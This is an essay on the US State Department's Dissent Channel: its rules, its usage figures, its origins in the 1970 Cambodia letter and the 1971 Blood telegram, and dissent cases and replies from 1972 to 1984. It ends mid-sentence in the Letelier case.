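# Formal Dissent Channels Inside Governments and Whether They Make Staying Worthwhile

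## What a formal dissent channel is and how the State Department's works

A dissent channel is an approved internal route by which staff can object to a decision and expect an answer. The best known is the US State Department's Dissent Channel, set up in 1971 and 1972, during the Vietnam War. A diplomat who thinks a policy is mistaken and cannot get the objection heard in the usual way can use the channel to write to the Secretary of State and a few other senior officials. The Secretary's staff must reply. Other US agencies have since built similar channels, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and NASA, each after an accident.

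In *Stifling Dissent*, a study of six agencies for the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, Van Schooten and Schwellenbach (2020) found that many federal employees consider dissent channels a waste of time and fear punishment for using them, although some users reported no retaliation. Berndt and Holzer are much more favorable in *The State Department Dissent Channel*. They argue that dissents feed into policy discussions and influence how leaders think about a problem years later, even when the policy doesn't change at the time. Both work for the department, Berndt as a historian and Holzer as a diplomat who used to oversee the channel, so they know the channel well but have some stake in its reputation.

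The argument matters most to officials who disagree with a policy and have not yet decided what to do. The economist Albert Hirschman called trying to change an organisation from within "voice" and leaving it "exit". The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) lists four options for American diplomats who object to an order: carry it out, ask for a posting it does not affect, write a dissent cable (any message sent through the Dissent Channel, whether telegram, memo or email), or resign. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach point out that employees must still obey lawful orders, however well the rules protect their dissent. Diplomats who write a cable and stay must therefore keep carrying out the policy while they wait for a reply.

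### Dissent, whistleblowing, grievances and ordinary argument

Federal law protects whistleblowers, meaning employees who disclose a violation of law, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority or a specific danger to public health or safety. A dissenter may accept that a policy is lawful and honestly run but think it a mistake. To get the same protection for a policy objection, an employee has to show the Merit Systems Protection Board, the tribunal for federal employment cases, that the policy's impropriety is not "debatable among reasonable people". Van Schooten and Schwellenbach call this a very high bar, and few foreign policy disputes seem likely to meet it. Another clause of the statute protects people who exercise a formal right of complaint or appeal. The Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals against whistleblowers, told Van Schooten and Schwellenbach that nobody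 had yet tested whether this clause covers a dissent channel.

What protection dissenters have comes mainly from the department's own rulebook, the Foreign Affairs Manual. The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) reproduces in full the chapter on dissent, which staff know by its number, 2 FAM 070. The chapter rests on the Secretary's general authority to manage the department, so a later Secretary could presumably withdraw the protection.

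Grievances about an employee's own treatment, such as a bad evaluation or an unwanted transfer, go through a separate procedure. The Dissent Channel excludes personnel and management questions unless they bear significantly on policy. According to Berndt and Holzer, some early messages dealt with management, waste or fraud, but the channel narrowed to foreign policy after the department gained an Office of Inspector General in 1986 and Congress passed whistleblower laws. One employee who had proposed reforms to how the department manages its people complained, in a remark printed in The Foreign Service Journal (2026), that the channel "exists only for policy concerns" and that the department had no good structure for dissent about anything else.

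Most disagreement happens in meetings, memos and drafts and never reaches a formal channel. Before acting on a proposal, the office in charge must seek the agreement, or "clearance", of every office with a substantial interest in it. If one of them dissents and the two sides cannot settle the matter, the State Department's *General Processing* (2023) requires that the proposal and the dissent both go to an authority superior to both offices, who decides between them. An objecting office can therefore force a senior official to make a decision, which an individual using the Dissent Channel cannot do. The Dissent Channel is for people whose own ambassador or office has already overruled their objection or will not pass it on. Someone reads their message and replies, but the channel does not give them a ruling on the dispute.

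### One cable, step by step

Most people who write dissent cables belong to the Foreign Service, the corps of US career diplomats. Its members serve at more than 260 posts in over 170 countries, according to *Trust is Gone* (2026), a survey by their union and professional body, the American Foreign Service Association (AFSA). Under the corps's "up-or-out" system, officers must win promotion within a set period or leave, so one lukewarm evaluation can do lasting harm. Much of 2 FAM 070 concerns ways to prevent that harm.

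A political officer at an embassy who thinks Washington is about to recognise a new military ruler too readily can use the State Department's dissent channel. A real cable of June 1982 urged conditions on recognising General Ríos Montt's presidency in Guatemala. The channel is open to US citizens on the department's regular staff and to retired employees it has rehired, but not to contractors, other retirees or non-citizens. The citizenship rule excludes many people, since in 2017 the Congressional Research Service counted 50,400 locally employed staff, largely foreign nationals, compared with 13,800 members of the Foreign Service and 11,200 civil servants.

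The subject also qualifies because it is a substantive question of foreign policy. Berndt and Holzer sort past messages by what the writers wanted. Some asked for a different policy altogether, some thought a particular action was too strong or too weak, and others appealed a decision they believed senior leaders had made, hoping to reopen it before it took effect. The messages have covered subjects as varied as Italian elections and arms sales to Pakistan.

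The department expects the officer to use the channel only after trying the normal routes and finding them closed or too slow. The officer may call the Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary's in-house policy office, for confidential advice on whether the case suits the channel. The staff runs the channel. It may reject a message that does not meet the criteria, and it distributes those it accepts and drafts the replies.

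The officer then writes a telegram or memorandum with the words "Dissent Channel" in the subject line. A mislabelled message may be misrouted or lose its confidentiality. The department's model text opens with the author's name and post, so the channel is confidential but not anonymous. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach think the lack of anonymity is a mistake, because fear of looking disloyal is a large part of what keeps people quiet. Nobody has to approve the wording. The department encourages the officer to show the draft to a supervisor but does not require it. An ambassador who receives such a message must authorise its prompt transmission, but doing so does not imply agreement.

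In Washington, the Policy Planning Staff must immediately send copies of the dissent message to the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary, the Under Secretary for Political Affairs (the department's third-ranking official), the Executive Secretary, and the chair of the Open Forum, who monitors the channel. The Open Forum is a staff body that Secretary Dean Rusk formalised in 1967 to bring alternative views into policy debate. If the author works for another eligible agency, the head of that agency also gets a copy. The director of Policy Planning may add other senior officials after considering the author's wishes.

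The director must acknowledge the message within two working days, and a substantive reply should follow, "normally" within 30 to 60 working days. The Open Forum's chair must clear the reply. This is the only outside check on it that the rules require, and it has not always been a strong one. Bird (1984), in *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, described a quarrel over a cable on economic sanctions against Poland. John Reinertson, then the Open Forum's chair, thought the reply inadequate and wrote directly to the Secretary. An aide in Policy Planning complained that Reinertson had not shown the memo to anyone there first. At the time, the Open Forum worked out of Policy Planning, the office whose replies it was supposed to check.

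Nobody may disclose the author or contents of a dissent cable beyond its permitted readers. The State Department threatens anyone who does so, or who punishes an author, with discipline ranging from a reprimand to dismissal and, in rare cases, criminal penalties. Supervisors may not mention a dissent cable unfavourably in an evaluation or mark an officer down for the judgements in it. An officer who suspects punishment for dissent, such as a bad evaluation or a transfer, reports it to the Office of Inspector General, the department's internal investigator, and copies the director of Policy Planning. The two offices confer, and the Inspector General's staff investigate if the complaint seems to warrant it. They can only recommend action, and senior officers decide what to do. An officer whose evaluation was affected by the dissent may also file a grievance.

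These protections are strong on paper, but Van Schooten and Schwellenbach found few public cases in which the department or its Inspector General had confirmed retaliation, and little indication that those responsible had faced consequences.

The State Department must answer a dissent message, but it does not have to reconsider the policy. The dissenter has no right to appeal a poor answer, and several former diplomats told Van Schooten and Schwellenbach that a reply may simply restate the administration's position. The two investigators therefore class the Dissent Channel as a way to report dissent, which works if leaders learn of a view their subordinates might have filtered out. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, officials must investigate a specialist's objection and settle on a formal position. There is some reason for the difference, since a panel of engineers can usually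 find out whether a safety calculation is wrong, but whether to recognise a general is a political choice that no panel of diplomats has the authority to make for the Secretary or the President.

### Which rules are in force in late 2026

The procedure above follows the text of April 1998, and three of the four agencies it covers no longer exist separately. Two of them, the US Information Agency and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, later merged into the State Department. The Trump administration dismantled the third, the US Agency for International Development (USAID), after January 2025. The core of the procedure was still in place in April 2017, when the Congressional Research Service described the same offices and deadlines.

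It is harder to establish who does the monitoring now. On 8 April 2025 the department removed the manual's descriptions of the Policy Planning Staff and the Open Forum, and replaced each with a one-line note that the section was "currently under review". The notes, in the State Department's *Office of the Secretary of State (S)* (2025), were still there in May 2026. The department did the same to the entries for the Secretary's chief of staff, the Operations Center and the protocol office, so the change should not be read as an attack on dissent in particular. Still, the Open Forum's chair is the only person outside Policy Planning who must approve a reply, and the department no longer publishes a description of where the Open Forum sits in the organisation.

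The channel itself still seems to exist. The State Department's *Post Organization* (2026), revised on 15 April 2026, retains a 2006 passage that allows staff who disagree with a report to object in writing "without fear of pressure or penalty", through the Dissent Channel if they wish. The passage cites 2 FAM 070. The department also revised its rules on employees' public statements in January 2026 and again on 2 September. The later version, *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026), exempts views sent through the department's "internal dissent channel" from the advance review required for articles and speeches. It lists legally protected whistleblower disclosures as a separate exemption, so it still distinguishes dissent from whistleblowing.

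There is also evidence of recent use. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reported that AFSA gave ten officers an award for a dissent cable opposing the dismantling of USAID. As of December 2026, then, 2 FAM 070 probably still governs the channel and still allows diplomats to send dissent cables. It is uncertain whether anyone independent of the Policy Planning Staff still checks the reply.

### How many people use it

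The department does not publish regular figures and keeps the files classified for decades, so every count depends on the access its author had. Berndt and Holzer give the fullest count, reporting 404 messages in the department's retired files and an average of almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017, with a record of 33 in 1977. Bird, a journalist who spent six months interviewing officials in 1984, reported 123 messages since the channel began and a 1977 peak of 28. The Congressional Research Service cites internal sources for more than 200 between 1971 and 1995. The Foreign Service Journal (2017) estimated about ten a year, and Van Schooten and Schwellenbach estimated between five and ten, excluding the surge of the late 1970s.

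These figures roughly agree on the average. They differ on 1977 and on the first two years, for which Berndt and Holzer count five messages and Bird counts four, all in 1972. Nobody has published a reconciliation. Part of the reason for the differences must be that Bird relied on interviews at a time when the cables were secret, while Berndt and Holzer draw on the department's holdings. Another reason may be that Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Melbourne, sent as many as a dozen of the 1977 messages. Several were routine reports on Australian strikes that the embassy had failed to forward, and two people could easily count them differently. For the early years, it is also unclear when to start counting, because the department announced a right to dissent in February 1971, issued its first instructions that November and officially created the channel in April 1972.

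The total of 404 covers retired files, so it probably misses recent messages still in active use. It also counts each message once, however many people signed it. Fifty-one diplomats signed a dissent over Syria in 2016, and nearly 1,000 reportedly signed one over the first travel ban in 2017, but each counts the same as a memo from a single officer.

Even so, the channel is little used. The department had roughly 25,000 Foreign Service and Civil Service employees in 2017, so nine messages a year is about one for every 2,800 people. Officials have never agreed on how to interpret the low numbers. When they fell in the early 1980s, to five in 1983, the Foreign Service's director general, Alfred Atherton, suggested to Bird that the decline might show "the success of the system", since officers could air their views in other ways. Reinertson blamed fear. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach heard much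 the same two explanations in 2020. It is impossible to tell from the count alone which is right, because an embassy would send very few cables whether its staff argued freely or didn't dare to.

### Six questions for comparing channels

Dissent channels vary so much in design that a general verdict on them would be of little use. Six questions cover the differences that matter to someone deciding whether to use one. Most of the questions are based on features that Van Schooten and Schwellenbach tabulated for each agency.

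| Question | The State Department's Dissent Channel |
|---|---|
| Who may use it? | US citizens on the regular staff; no contractors, ordinary retirees or foreign nationals |
| Who must answer, and by when? | The Policy Planning Staff: acknowledgement in two working days, reply normally in 30 to 60; no appeal |
| What record does it leave? | The Policy Planning Staff stores the messages, which later pass into classified retired files |
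| Who outside can see it? | Nobody as a matter of course; some older messages are now public |
| Can it stop the action? | No |
| What protects the user? | The department's own bans on reprisal and disclosure, with investigation by the Inspector General; protection under statute is untested |

A dissent message leaves a record that somebody objected, which is more valuable than it may seem, but the record may not become public until after the diplomat who wrote it has retired. In 2018 the department declassified many early messages after a request under the Freedom of Information Act, and Berndt and Holzer note that all of these are at least 35 years old. Congress does not automatically see the messages either. In 2017 the Congressional Research Service was still asking whether legislators should be notified of them, and whether wider access would discourage people from writing them.

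Officials don't have to delay a decision while a dissent cable awaits a reply, and twelve weeks is a long time to wait in a crisis. Bird describes an officer at a consulate in Poland who used the channel to warn that martial law was coming. General Jaruzelski imposed it shortly afterwards, and the officer never received an answer.

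## Cambodia, the Blood telegram and the creation of the channel, 1970–1972

The Dissent Channel came out of two protests against the Nixon administration and a management reform that began before both. The protests were a 1970 letter to the Secretary of State about the invasion of Cambodia and a 1971 telegram from the American consulate in Dhaka about killings by the Pakistani army.

### The Cambodia letter

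President Nixon announced on 30 April 1970 that American troops were going into Cambodia. A group of Foreign Service officers wrote to Secretary of State William Rogers to condemn the decision, and someone leaked the letter to the press while it was still circulating for signatures. According to Berndt and Holzer, Nixon telephoned U. Alexis Johnson, the department's senior official for political affairs, in the middle of the night and demanded that he fire the signers immediately. Johnson later said he put the President off. The signers kept their jobs but came under intense pressure to keep quiet.

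The Foreign Service Journal's *The Macomber Era, 1969-73* (2003) tells a similar story, in which John Irwin, the department's second-ranking official, resisted Nixon's personal demand to discipline officers for protesting against the war. Irwin did not join the department until September 1970, so either Nixon made another demand later or the magazine names the wrong man.

Accounts also differ on when the officers wrote the letter. Berndt and Holzer put it in November 1970. The historian Hannah Gurman (2011), in *Dissent in the Kissinger Era*, puts it in April, when Nixon announced the invasion, and Bird puts it just before Nixon's decision. November is too late, because the June issue of The Foreign Service Journal (1970) had already described several protests to Rogers that followed the President's decision, one of which had become public. The issue also printed a letter that AFSA's board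 had sent Nixon on 11 May because it was worried about the press coverage. The officers therefore probably wrote their letter in the first days of May. Berndt and Holzer may have confused it with the department's reform report, which reached Rogers on 20 November.

Sources disagree on how many people signed. Gurman counts 20 Foreign Service officers, Bird 50, and Berndt and Holzer more than 50. A letter from the FBI (1970) to Nixon, also dated 11 May, describes Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat, asking Ambassador William Sullivan whether he was among the 250 people at the State Department who had signed. Sullivan had not signed, but he agreed to join the signers at Harriman's house on 17 May. RallyPoint's *Nixon defends invasion of Cambodia*, a reposted account with little authority, also gives a figure of more than 250, which includes foreign-aid employees. The counts of about 50 and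 about 250 are compatible if some 200 other staff signed alongside about 50 Foreign Service officers. Gurman's 20 may come from an early copy of the signers' letter.

The FBI attributed its information to "extremely sensitive sources", which evidently meant wiretaps. The White House had been tapping officials' telephones since 1969 to find out who was talking to reporters. So within days of the leak, Nixon was receiving reports of what diplomats were telling their friends about the letter. In the same document, the FBI reported that Morton Halperin, a former White House aide, had resigned as a consultant, apparently over Cambodia. Halperin planned no press release but intended to "quietly tell people" so that anyone who wanted to write about it could.

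AFSA's board tried to reassure the President with a letter declaring that once he had made a decision, the Foreign Service owed him its full loyalty and support. Some members complained that nobody had questioned their loyalty and that the board had in effect disowned the signers. The board stood by the letter, but in the same issue of the magazine it argued that the government needed more "reasoned and responsible dissenting views" before it made decisions, and it hoped the department's reformers would find a formal way to supply them. The Dissent Channel would go further than the board had suggested, by letting officers object to a policy already in force.

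On 14 May, Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, told Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, that the President wanted a list of "friends and opponents" in the Foreign Service. The papers in the State Department's *Managing the Department of State* show that Nixon's suspicion of diplomats was older than the Cambodia letter. In early April a former official named Turner Shelton had complained to Kissinger that many diplomats were loyal to earlier presidents, and Nixon had written "He's right, of course" on Kissinger's summary. Shelton supplied names in July. Kissinger's aide Alexander Haig, who did not fully agree with Shelton's choices, then sent Haldeman a list of people to remove from key positions. Haldeman was to discuss it with William Macomber, who was in charge of both the department's administration and its reforms.

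### Macomber's reforms

Macomber had announced the reforms in a speech on 14 January 1970, more than three months before the invasion. The speech was mainly about management, which he thought diplomats neglected. The White House took little interest. Anthony Lake, then on Kissinger's staff, advised Kissinger that the text was not worth "more than a quick skim". In July Macomber was still drafting points that Rogers might use to interest the President in the reforms.

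The department set up 13 task forces of about 20 members each, drawn from its own staff and other agencies. Most dealt with subjects such as promotion, training and recruitment, but one covered "openness in the foreign affairs community" and another the "stimulation of creativity". Staff in Washington and abroad commented on the drafts over the summer. The final reports filled 610 pages and contained about 500 recommendations, including one that officers should be free to submit a dissenting statement.

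Dissent was therefore a small part of a large programme. The Foreign Service Journal's account of Macomber's years gives more space to other changes, such as letting officers read their secret evaluations and no longer expecting unpaid work from diplomats' wives. It describes Macomber as a sincere and energetic reformer who took up ideas that younger AFSA members were already promoting, but says that reluctant administrators watered many of them down. AFSA members regarded the reforms as partly their own. In an open letter to Macomber in The Foreign Service Journal (1971), the chairman of AFSA's board asked the department to publish draft regulations in advance, so that staff could keep taking part in a process "they themselves have set in motion".

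The recommendation on dissent took effect with Management Reform Bulletin No. 9, of 23 February 1971. An officer who had weighed all the views and still could not agree with a report or recommendation could now submit a dissenting statement "without fear of pressure or penalty", a phrase still in the department's manual. The change appeared in a section on how to run a diplomatic post. As Berndt and Holzer point out, it did not establish who could dissent, who should receive the statement or what the recipient had to do about it. The staff in Dhaka used the new provision six weeks later.

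### The telegram from Dhaka

In 1971 Pakistan had two parts, one on each side of India. The Awami League, the main party in the east, had won a majority in a national election, but on 25 March the military government of General Yahya Khan sent in the army. Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka (then spelled Dacca), reported what followed by cable. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that has published many of the cables, one of 28 March, headed "Selective Genocide", described a "reign of terror" and growing evidence that the authorities were singling out Hindus and Awami League supporters. On 30 March Blood forwarded an American's account of soldiers shooting students at Dhaka University. The next day he estimated that between 4,000 and 6,000 people had died since the crackdown began. Kenneth Keating, the ambassador in India, urged Washington to condemn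 the violence publicly.

On 6 April the consulate sent the message now known as the Blood telegram. Bell, Bourquein and colleagues, in *Telegram From the Consulate General in Dacca to the Department of State*, opened by mentioning the task force proposals on "openness", so they plainly saw themselves as acting under the new policy. They then declared "strong dissent" from American policy towards East Pakistan. They wrote that their government had failed to denounce atrocities or the suppression of democracy, and had not acted forcefully to protect its own citizens, while trying to placate Yahya's government. Many people, they said, would see this as "moral bankruptcy". They found it ironic that the Soviet Union had sent Yahya a message defending democracy while the United States treated the conflict, in which "unfortunately the overworked term genocide is applicable", as Pakistan's internal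 affair.

The telegram contained few specific requests. The dissenters wanted the United States to redefine its interests and redirect its policies, and promised proposals in a separate message. In their follow-up of 10 April, they called the martial law regime's legitimacy dubious and rejected the idea that it was simply a government using force against citizens who defied it. Berndt and Holzer describe the telegram as an appeal to Nixon to intervene and stop the violence. This slightly overstates the text, in which the dissenters complain that Washington had chosen not to intervene "even morally" and ask mainly for condemnation and a change of course.

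Twenty people from the consulate and the local offices of USAID and the US Information Service signed the telegram. Berndt and Holzer mention only seven signers. They may have been thinking of the seven South Asia specialists in one of the department's bureaus who wrote to Rogers the same day, with two colleagues from elsewhere, to support the telegram.

Blood was not among the signers. In paragraphs added at the end, he wrote that he shared their views but did not think it appropriate to sign while he was in charge of the post. He authorised the telegram because the staff thought the matter urgent and had no other means of communication. He also made his own argument, which relied less on morality. He wrote that the Bengalis would probably win and set up an independent Bangladesh, and that it would be foolish for the United States to throw away the Awami League's good will through "one-sided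 support to the likely loser".

The department replied within a day. Joseph Sisco, the assistant secretary for the region, drafted the answer and Rogers approved it. Sisco wrote that reports of atrocities conflicted. He added that the department had not been silent, and reviewed its spokesman's statements since 26 March. One expressed concern about loss of life, but none addressed the atrocities the consulate had reported. The ambassador in Islamabad, Joseph Farland, was more sympathetic. He defended the staff's right to express their views and suggested reviewing the policy of staying out of Pakistan's internal affairs.

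The dissenters had sent their telegram through ordinary communications with a low classification, and officials in Washington restricted its distribution only after it arrived. Kissinger suggested in his memoirs that the consulate had chosen the low classification to get the telegram widely read. Whether or not he was right, an internal protest could come close to being a leak when there were no rules about who should receive it.

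Blood's career suffered because of the telegram. Nixon and Kissinger had him recalled from Dhaka, where he had expected to serve another tour, and he went to a job in the department's personnel office. He later ran the embassy in New Delhi as its acting head but never became an ambassador. AFSA gave him an award for dissent in 1971. Gurman's 2017 article in The Nation, *The History of the State Department’s Dissent Channel*, describes how the department also moved some later users of the channel away from the regions they knew, though it dismissed remarkably few.

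### What policy did next

Nixon did not change course. In *Backchannel Message From the Ambassador to Pakistan (Farland) to the Presidentʼs Assistant*, Farland (1971) answered a presidential inquiry on 21 April by advising the United States to keep enough of a relationship with Pakistan to retain some influence. A week later Kissinger sent Nixon a paper with several options. Both men preferred to work through Yahya and try to move him towards a settlement. Nixon wrote at the end of the paper, "To all hands: Don't squeeze Yahya at this time."

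The case for staying quiet was that public condemnation might have lost Washington its influence over Yahya without saving anyone. Kissinger's staff hoped that quiet diplomacy would persuade him to prevent a famine and let refugees return. By September the embassy in Islamabad reported that the repression of intellectuals continued on a smaller scale. But the overall results were poor. In August India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, told Nixon that about seven million refugees had crossed into India and that the flow had not slowed.

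Nixon also had a motive in Yahya's help with arranging contacts with China, which the staff in Dhaka presumably did not know about. Kissinger visited China secretly in July, and Nixon thanked Yahya in a handwritten letter on 7 August. At a meeting four days later, Nixon warned that a war between India and Pakistan could wreck the new relationship with Beijing. He also refused to judge Pakistan's government by what it had done in the east, arguing that by that standard the United States would have to break off relations with every Communist government.

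The signers had relied on a recent policy paper which, they wrote, defined American interests in Pakistan as mainly humanitarian, not strategic. For the White House this was no longer true. Officers at a distant post can describe what is happening around them better than anyone in Washington, but their case for a different policy may depend on assumptions that secret diplomacy has made outdated. Still, knowing about the secret diplomacy with China would not have weakened Blood's prediction that Pakistan would lose the east. Kissinger apparently agreed with him, telling Keating on 3 June that Nixon wanted to give Yahya a few months but that East Pakistan would eventually become independent.

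India and Pakistan went to war in December. Nixon approved transferring aircraft to Pakistan through Iran and Jordan, although one of Kissinger's staff had advised that it was illegal. The United States also sent a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier into the Bay of Bengal. Pakistan's forces in the east surrendered on 16 December, and Bangladesh became independent. The dissenters had thought this outcome likely, and the United States had backed the losing side, much as Blood had feared.

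### From a right to dissent to a channel

On 4 November 1971, the department cabled its posts the first instructions for submitting dissents. The cable, quoted by Berndt and Holzer, emphasized that "all expressions of dissent remain, at least in the first instance, in-house". February's bulletin had promised officers protection from punishment, but the department was now also trying to control where their objections went. Concern about leaks probably influenced the timing. In June the New York Times had begun to publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the White House had become obsessed with leaks.

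The Open Forum's chair objected to the new procedure because it didn't require anyone to act on a dissent. The Forum asked the department to make one office responsible for sending dissents to a small group of senior officials and for responding to each recommendation. The department agreed to much of this. On 8 April 1972, a year and two days after the Blood telegram, it formally created the Dissent Channel and put the Policy Planning Staff in charge of handling messages and replies.

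The Dissent Channel did not formally exist when the Blood telegram was sent, though people often call the telegram the first dissent cable. A better candidate is a message from New Delhi, which the State Department's *Some Adjustment of U.S. Policy in the South Asian Crisis* (1971) lists among released dissents from the region. It was sent on 15 December 1971, the day before Pakistan's surrender, and the department replied on 10 January. Bird's count for the first two years is one lower than Berndt and Holzer's. Bird may have missed this message, or left it out because it predated the channel's formal creation.

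### Reform or a way to stop leaks?

Suspicion about the department's motives appeared almost at once. Bird recounts that on 21 November 1971, less than three weeks after the cable to posts, the New York Times suggested that the channel was meant to curb leaks. Gurman makes a broader version of this argument in her 2011 essay, which continues in The Foreign Service Journal (2011), where she describes the channel as a form of public relations. In her account, the administration presented it as a way to give ordinary diplomats more influence, but its real success was in quelling dissent "in a way that the public could actually support".

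In The Nation, Gurman contrasts this public enthusiasm with Nixon's private remark to Kissinger: "When a bureaucrat deliberately thumbs his nose, we're going to get him." She also quotes Macomber, who said that nobody had pushed harder than he had for the right to dissent, but added, "we want to keep it in the house." This is her best evidence because it shows that the official who ran the reforms was thinking about confidentiality as well as openness.

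It does not show that Macomber's interest in dissent was a pretence. The reforms were under way before the Cambodia letter and drew on demands that AFSA's younger members had been making since the 1960s. The White House does not seem to have directed them either. Kissinger's staff thought the opening speech hardly worth reading, and a policy designed by Nixon would probably have begun with firings. Berndt and Holzer are therefore right to treat the channel as a product of institutional reform as well as of the war. But their account, written from inside the department, presents the in-house rule mainly as a way to encourage candour and gives little attention to how useful it was to an administration hunting for leakers.

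Reformers in the department could listen to staff and control them at the same time. In January 1969 Nicholas Katzenbach, the outgoing Under Secretary, advised Rogers to appoint an ombudsman for employees with complaints about their treatment. Katzenbach thought the complaints deserved a hearing, but he also warned that Congress was taking an interest. "By taking this step on your own you can help control developments," he wrote. Macomber could have supported a dissent procedure for a similar mix of reasons.

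Different people most likely contributed different parts of the channel. The task forces, which grew out of AFSA's campaign, produced the right to dissent, and the department's managers added the demand for confidentiality when leaks became a greater worry. The Open Forum pressed for the duty to reply. Leak control alone explains that duty least well, because a department that cared only about keeping protests out of the newspapers could have left the November instructions as they were. But officers who expect an answer from the Secretary also have less reason to take their objections to a reporter.

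## Dissent cables from 1972 to 1984 and what became of them

For decades, outsiders could find out what diplomats had written in dissent cables only by asking them. Bird did so in dozens of interviews and described more than 20 of the classified messages. About a dozen came from Arthur Purcell in Melbourne and several from one officer in Bonn, so the messages amount to 14 separate cases. The early messages released in 2018, along with the department's replies, make it possible to check some of Bird's findings and add to them.

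### What Bird could find out

Bird does not seem to have read any of the cables, and depended on what people remembered and were willing to tell. They probably remembered the cables that had caused arguments. The Foreign Service Journal reported in 2011 that about 50 of the first 200 messages dealt with general subjects such as housing allowances, but Bird's sample contains almost nothing of that sort.

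Relying on memory also led to at least one mistake. Bird says the first dissent cable was Jack Perry's protest against the 1972 Christmas bombing of North Vietnam, and places it on the eve of Nixon's summit with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. The summit took place in May, seven months before the Christmas bombing. History News Network's *Department of State's Dissent Channel Revealed* lists a dissent against the 1972 bombing of fuel depots at Haiphong, which fits the date of the summit much better, so somebody may have confused the two bombing campaigns.

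The National Security Archive obtained the released files through a lawsuit, after Congress had stopped agencies from withholding internal deliberations more than 25 years old. The department blacked out most of the authors' names. The files also tend to end with the reply, so they record what officials told the dissenter but not what the officials did afterwards.

### Road signs, UN budgets and the Khmer Rouge

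According to Bird, one of the cables clearly got what its author wanted. An officer in Panama warned that the Pan American highway was so dangerous for American travellers that it needed warning signs. The request did not require anyone in Washington to give up a policy, and the signs were put up.

An officer in Geneva won a compromise with a dissent cable in 1984. Gregory Newell, the assistant secretary in charge of UN policy, had ordered American delegations to oppose every proposal for new spending by UN organisations. The officer pointed out that this would force the United States to vote against a study of human rights in Soviet-occupied Afghanistan, which the Reagan administration would probably have welcomed. The officer wanted each delegation to decide for itself.

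Newell objected strenuously, but Elliott Abrams, the assistant secretary for humanitarian affairs, supported the cable. The dispute went twice to the Under Secretary for Political Affairs, Lawrence Eagleburger, and the Deputy Secretary, Kenneth Dam. They kept Newell's rule and gave the delegations no new discretion, but they let Jeane Kirkpatrick, the ambassador to the UN, instruct a delegation to vote for a particular item.

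The cable that came closest to reversing a major decision was about Cambodia. Vietnam had invaded and driven out the Khmer Rouge, whose government had killed well over a million people, but the Khmer Rouge still claimed Cambodia's seat at the UN. Junior officers at the American mission in New York objected to voting to let them keep it. Donald McHenry, a senior diplomat there, disagreed with the officers but thought their argument deserved a serious debate and helped redraft the cable. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance read it and changed his mind.

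The department's East Asia bureau then persuaded Vance to return to the original decision. Its officials believed that unseating the Khmer Rouge would reward Vietnamese aggression and alienate the non-Communist countries of Southeast Asia. The argument was serious, and at least one officer who told Bird about the episode still agreed with it. But the bureau could keep arguing with Vance in person, while the junior officers in New York had made their case in one message. Abrams and McHenry had each helped a cable get a hearing, but a dissenter without such a sponsor has nobody to answer objections once the meeting starts.

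### What other dissenters got in reply

Most of Bird's cables changed nothing. Arthur Lowrie, the political counselor in Cairo, criticised the Camp David accords between Egypt and Israel. Other officers objected to the military build-up in the Persian Gulf, to the handling of relations with West Germany and to a bill that would have barred aid to an "unfriendly" country, probably Vietnam.

Samuel Peale, the second-ranking officer at the embassy in the United Arab Emirates, protested in 1975 when the department decided to restore full relations with Sudan. Gunmen had murdered two American diplomats there, and Peale had worked with one of them. He meant to send an ordinary cable, but the ambassador, Michael Sterner, thought it unsuitable and suggested the Dissent Channel. Sterner called the department's answer "typically mealy-mouthed".

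Some of the released replies are better than that. In July 1972 an officer in Honduras protested that the United States was standing by while Burundi's Tutsi-led government massacred Hutus. The State Department (1972) answered in 13 days with a detailed account of its efforts. It had sent $80,000 of relief supplies, then suspended further aid when it learned that Burundian officials were keeping it from Hutus. It had asked three African heads of state to intervene, but only Zaire's President Mobutu sent an envoy, and it had encouraged a UN mission. The officer could hardly have known most of this. But the department ended its letter by declaring that Washington was "doing the maximum within its limited capabilities", and it did not discuss what else the United States might try.

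Alexander Peaslee, who ran the consulate in Halifax, Canada, got much less. In *U.S. Government Responsibility for My Lai*, Peaslee (1972) explained that he was retiring at 50 partly because he did not want to be associated with a government that had been so slow to act over the massacre of Vietnamese villagers by American soldiers. Retiring officers no longer had to write to the Secretary to explain why they were leaving, so he used the Dissent Channel instead and asked the department to send his message to every Foreign Service officer. The department acknowledged receipt and said the message would keep its restricted marking because the channel was for "internal expression of views". It did not address My Lai. Peaslee was combining voice with exit, and because he was already leaving, the department had little reason to persuade him.

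An embassy officer in Honduras complained in 1974 that members of Congress were making illegal requests, such as to smuggle gemstones in the diplomatic pouch and to have embassy staff find them female companions. According to History News Network, the State Department replied that its guidance on congressional travel was "adequate".

Dissents that matched a change already under way are harder to classify. USAID's *Normalization of Relations with Vietnam*, written by an official in March 1977, supported an earlier dissenter who wanted Vietnam to have access to the International Monetary Fund and the development banks. The official also wanted Congress to repeal wartime restrictions on trade and aid. Anthony Lake, who had resigned from Kissinger's staff over Cambodia in 1970 and now ran the Policy Planning Staff, replied that the new Carter administration had already stopped opposing loans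 to Vietnam from these institutions. He described the dissenters' economic suggestions and the direction of policy as "essentially in harmony" but made no promise about the restrictions. It would be generous to count this as a success for the channel, since the policy changed mainly because voters had replaced the President.

In 1976, a car bomb in Washington killed Orlando Letelier, an exiled Chilean socialist, and Ronni Moffitt, an American. Investigators traced the murders to Chile's secret police, but the Chilean Supreme Court refused to extradite its former head, General Manuel Contreras, and two subordinates. The State Department's Latin America bureau proposed leaving the case to Chile's military courts. Four officials who had worked on the case or on Chile dissented in *The Letelier/Moffitt Assassinations* (1979), arguing that those courts would do nothing unless the United States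 forced them to.

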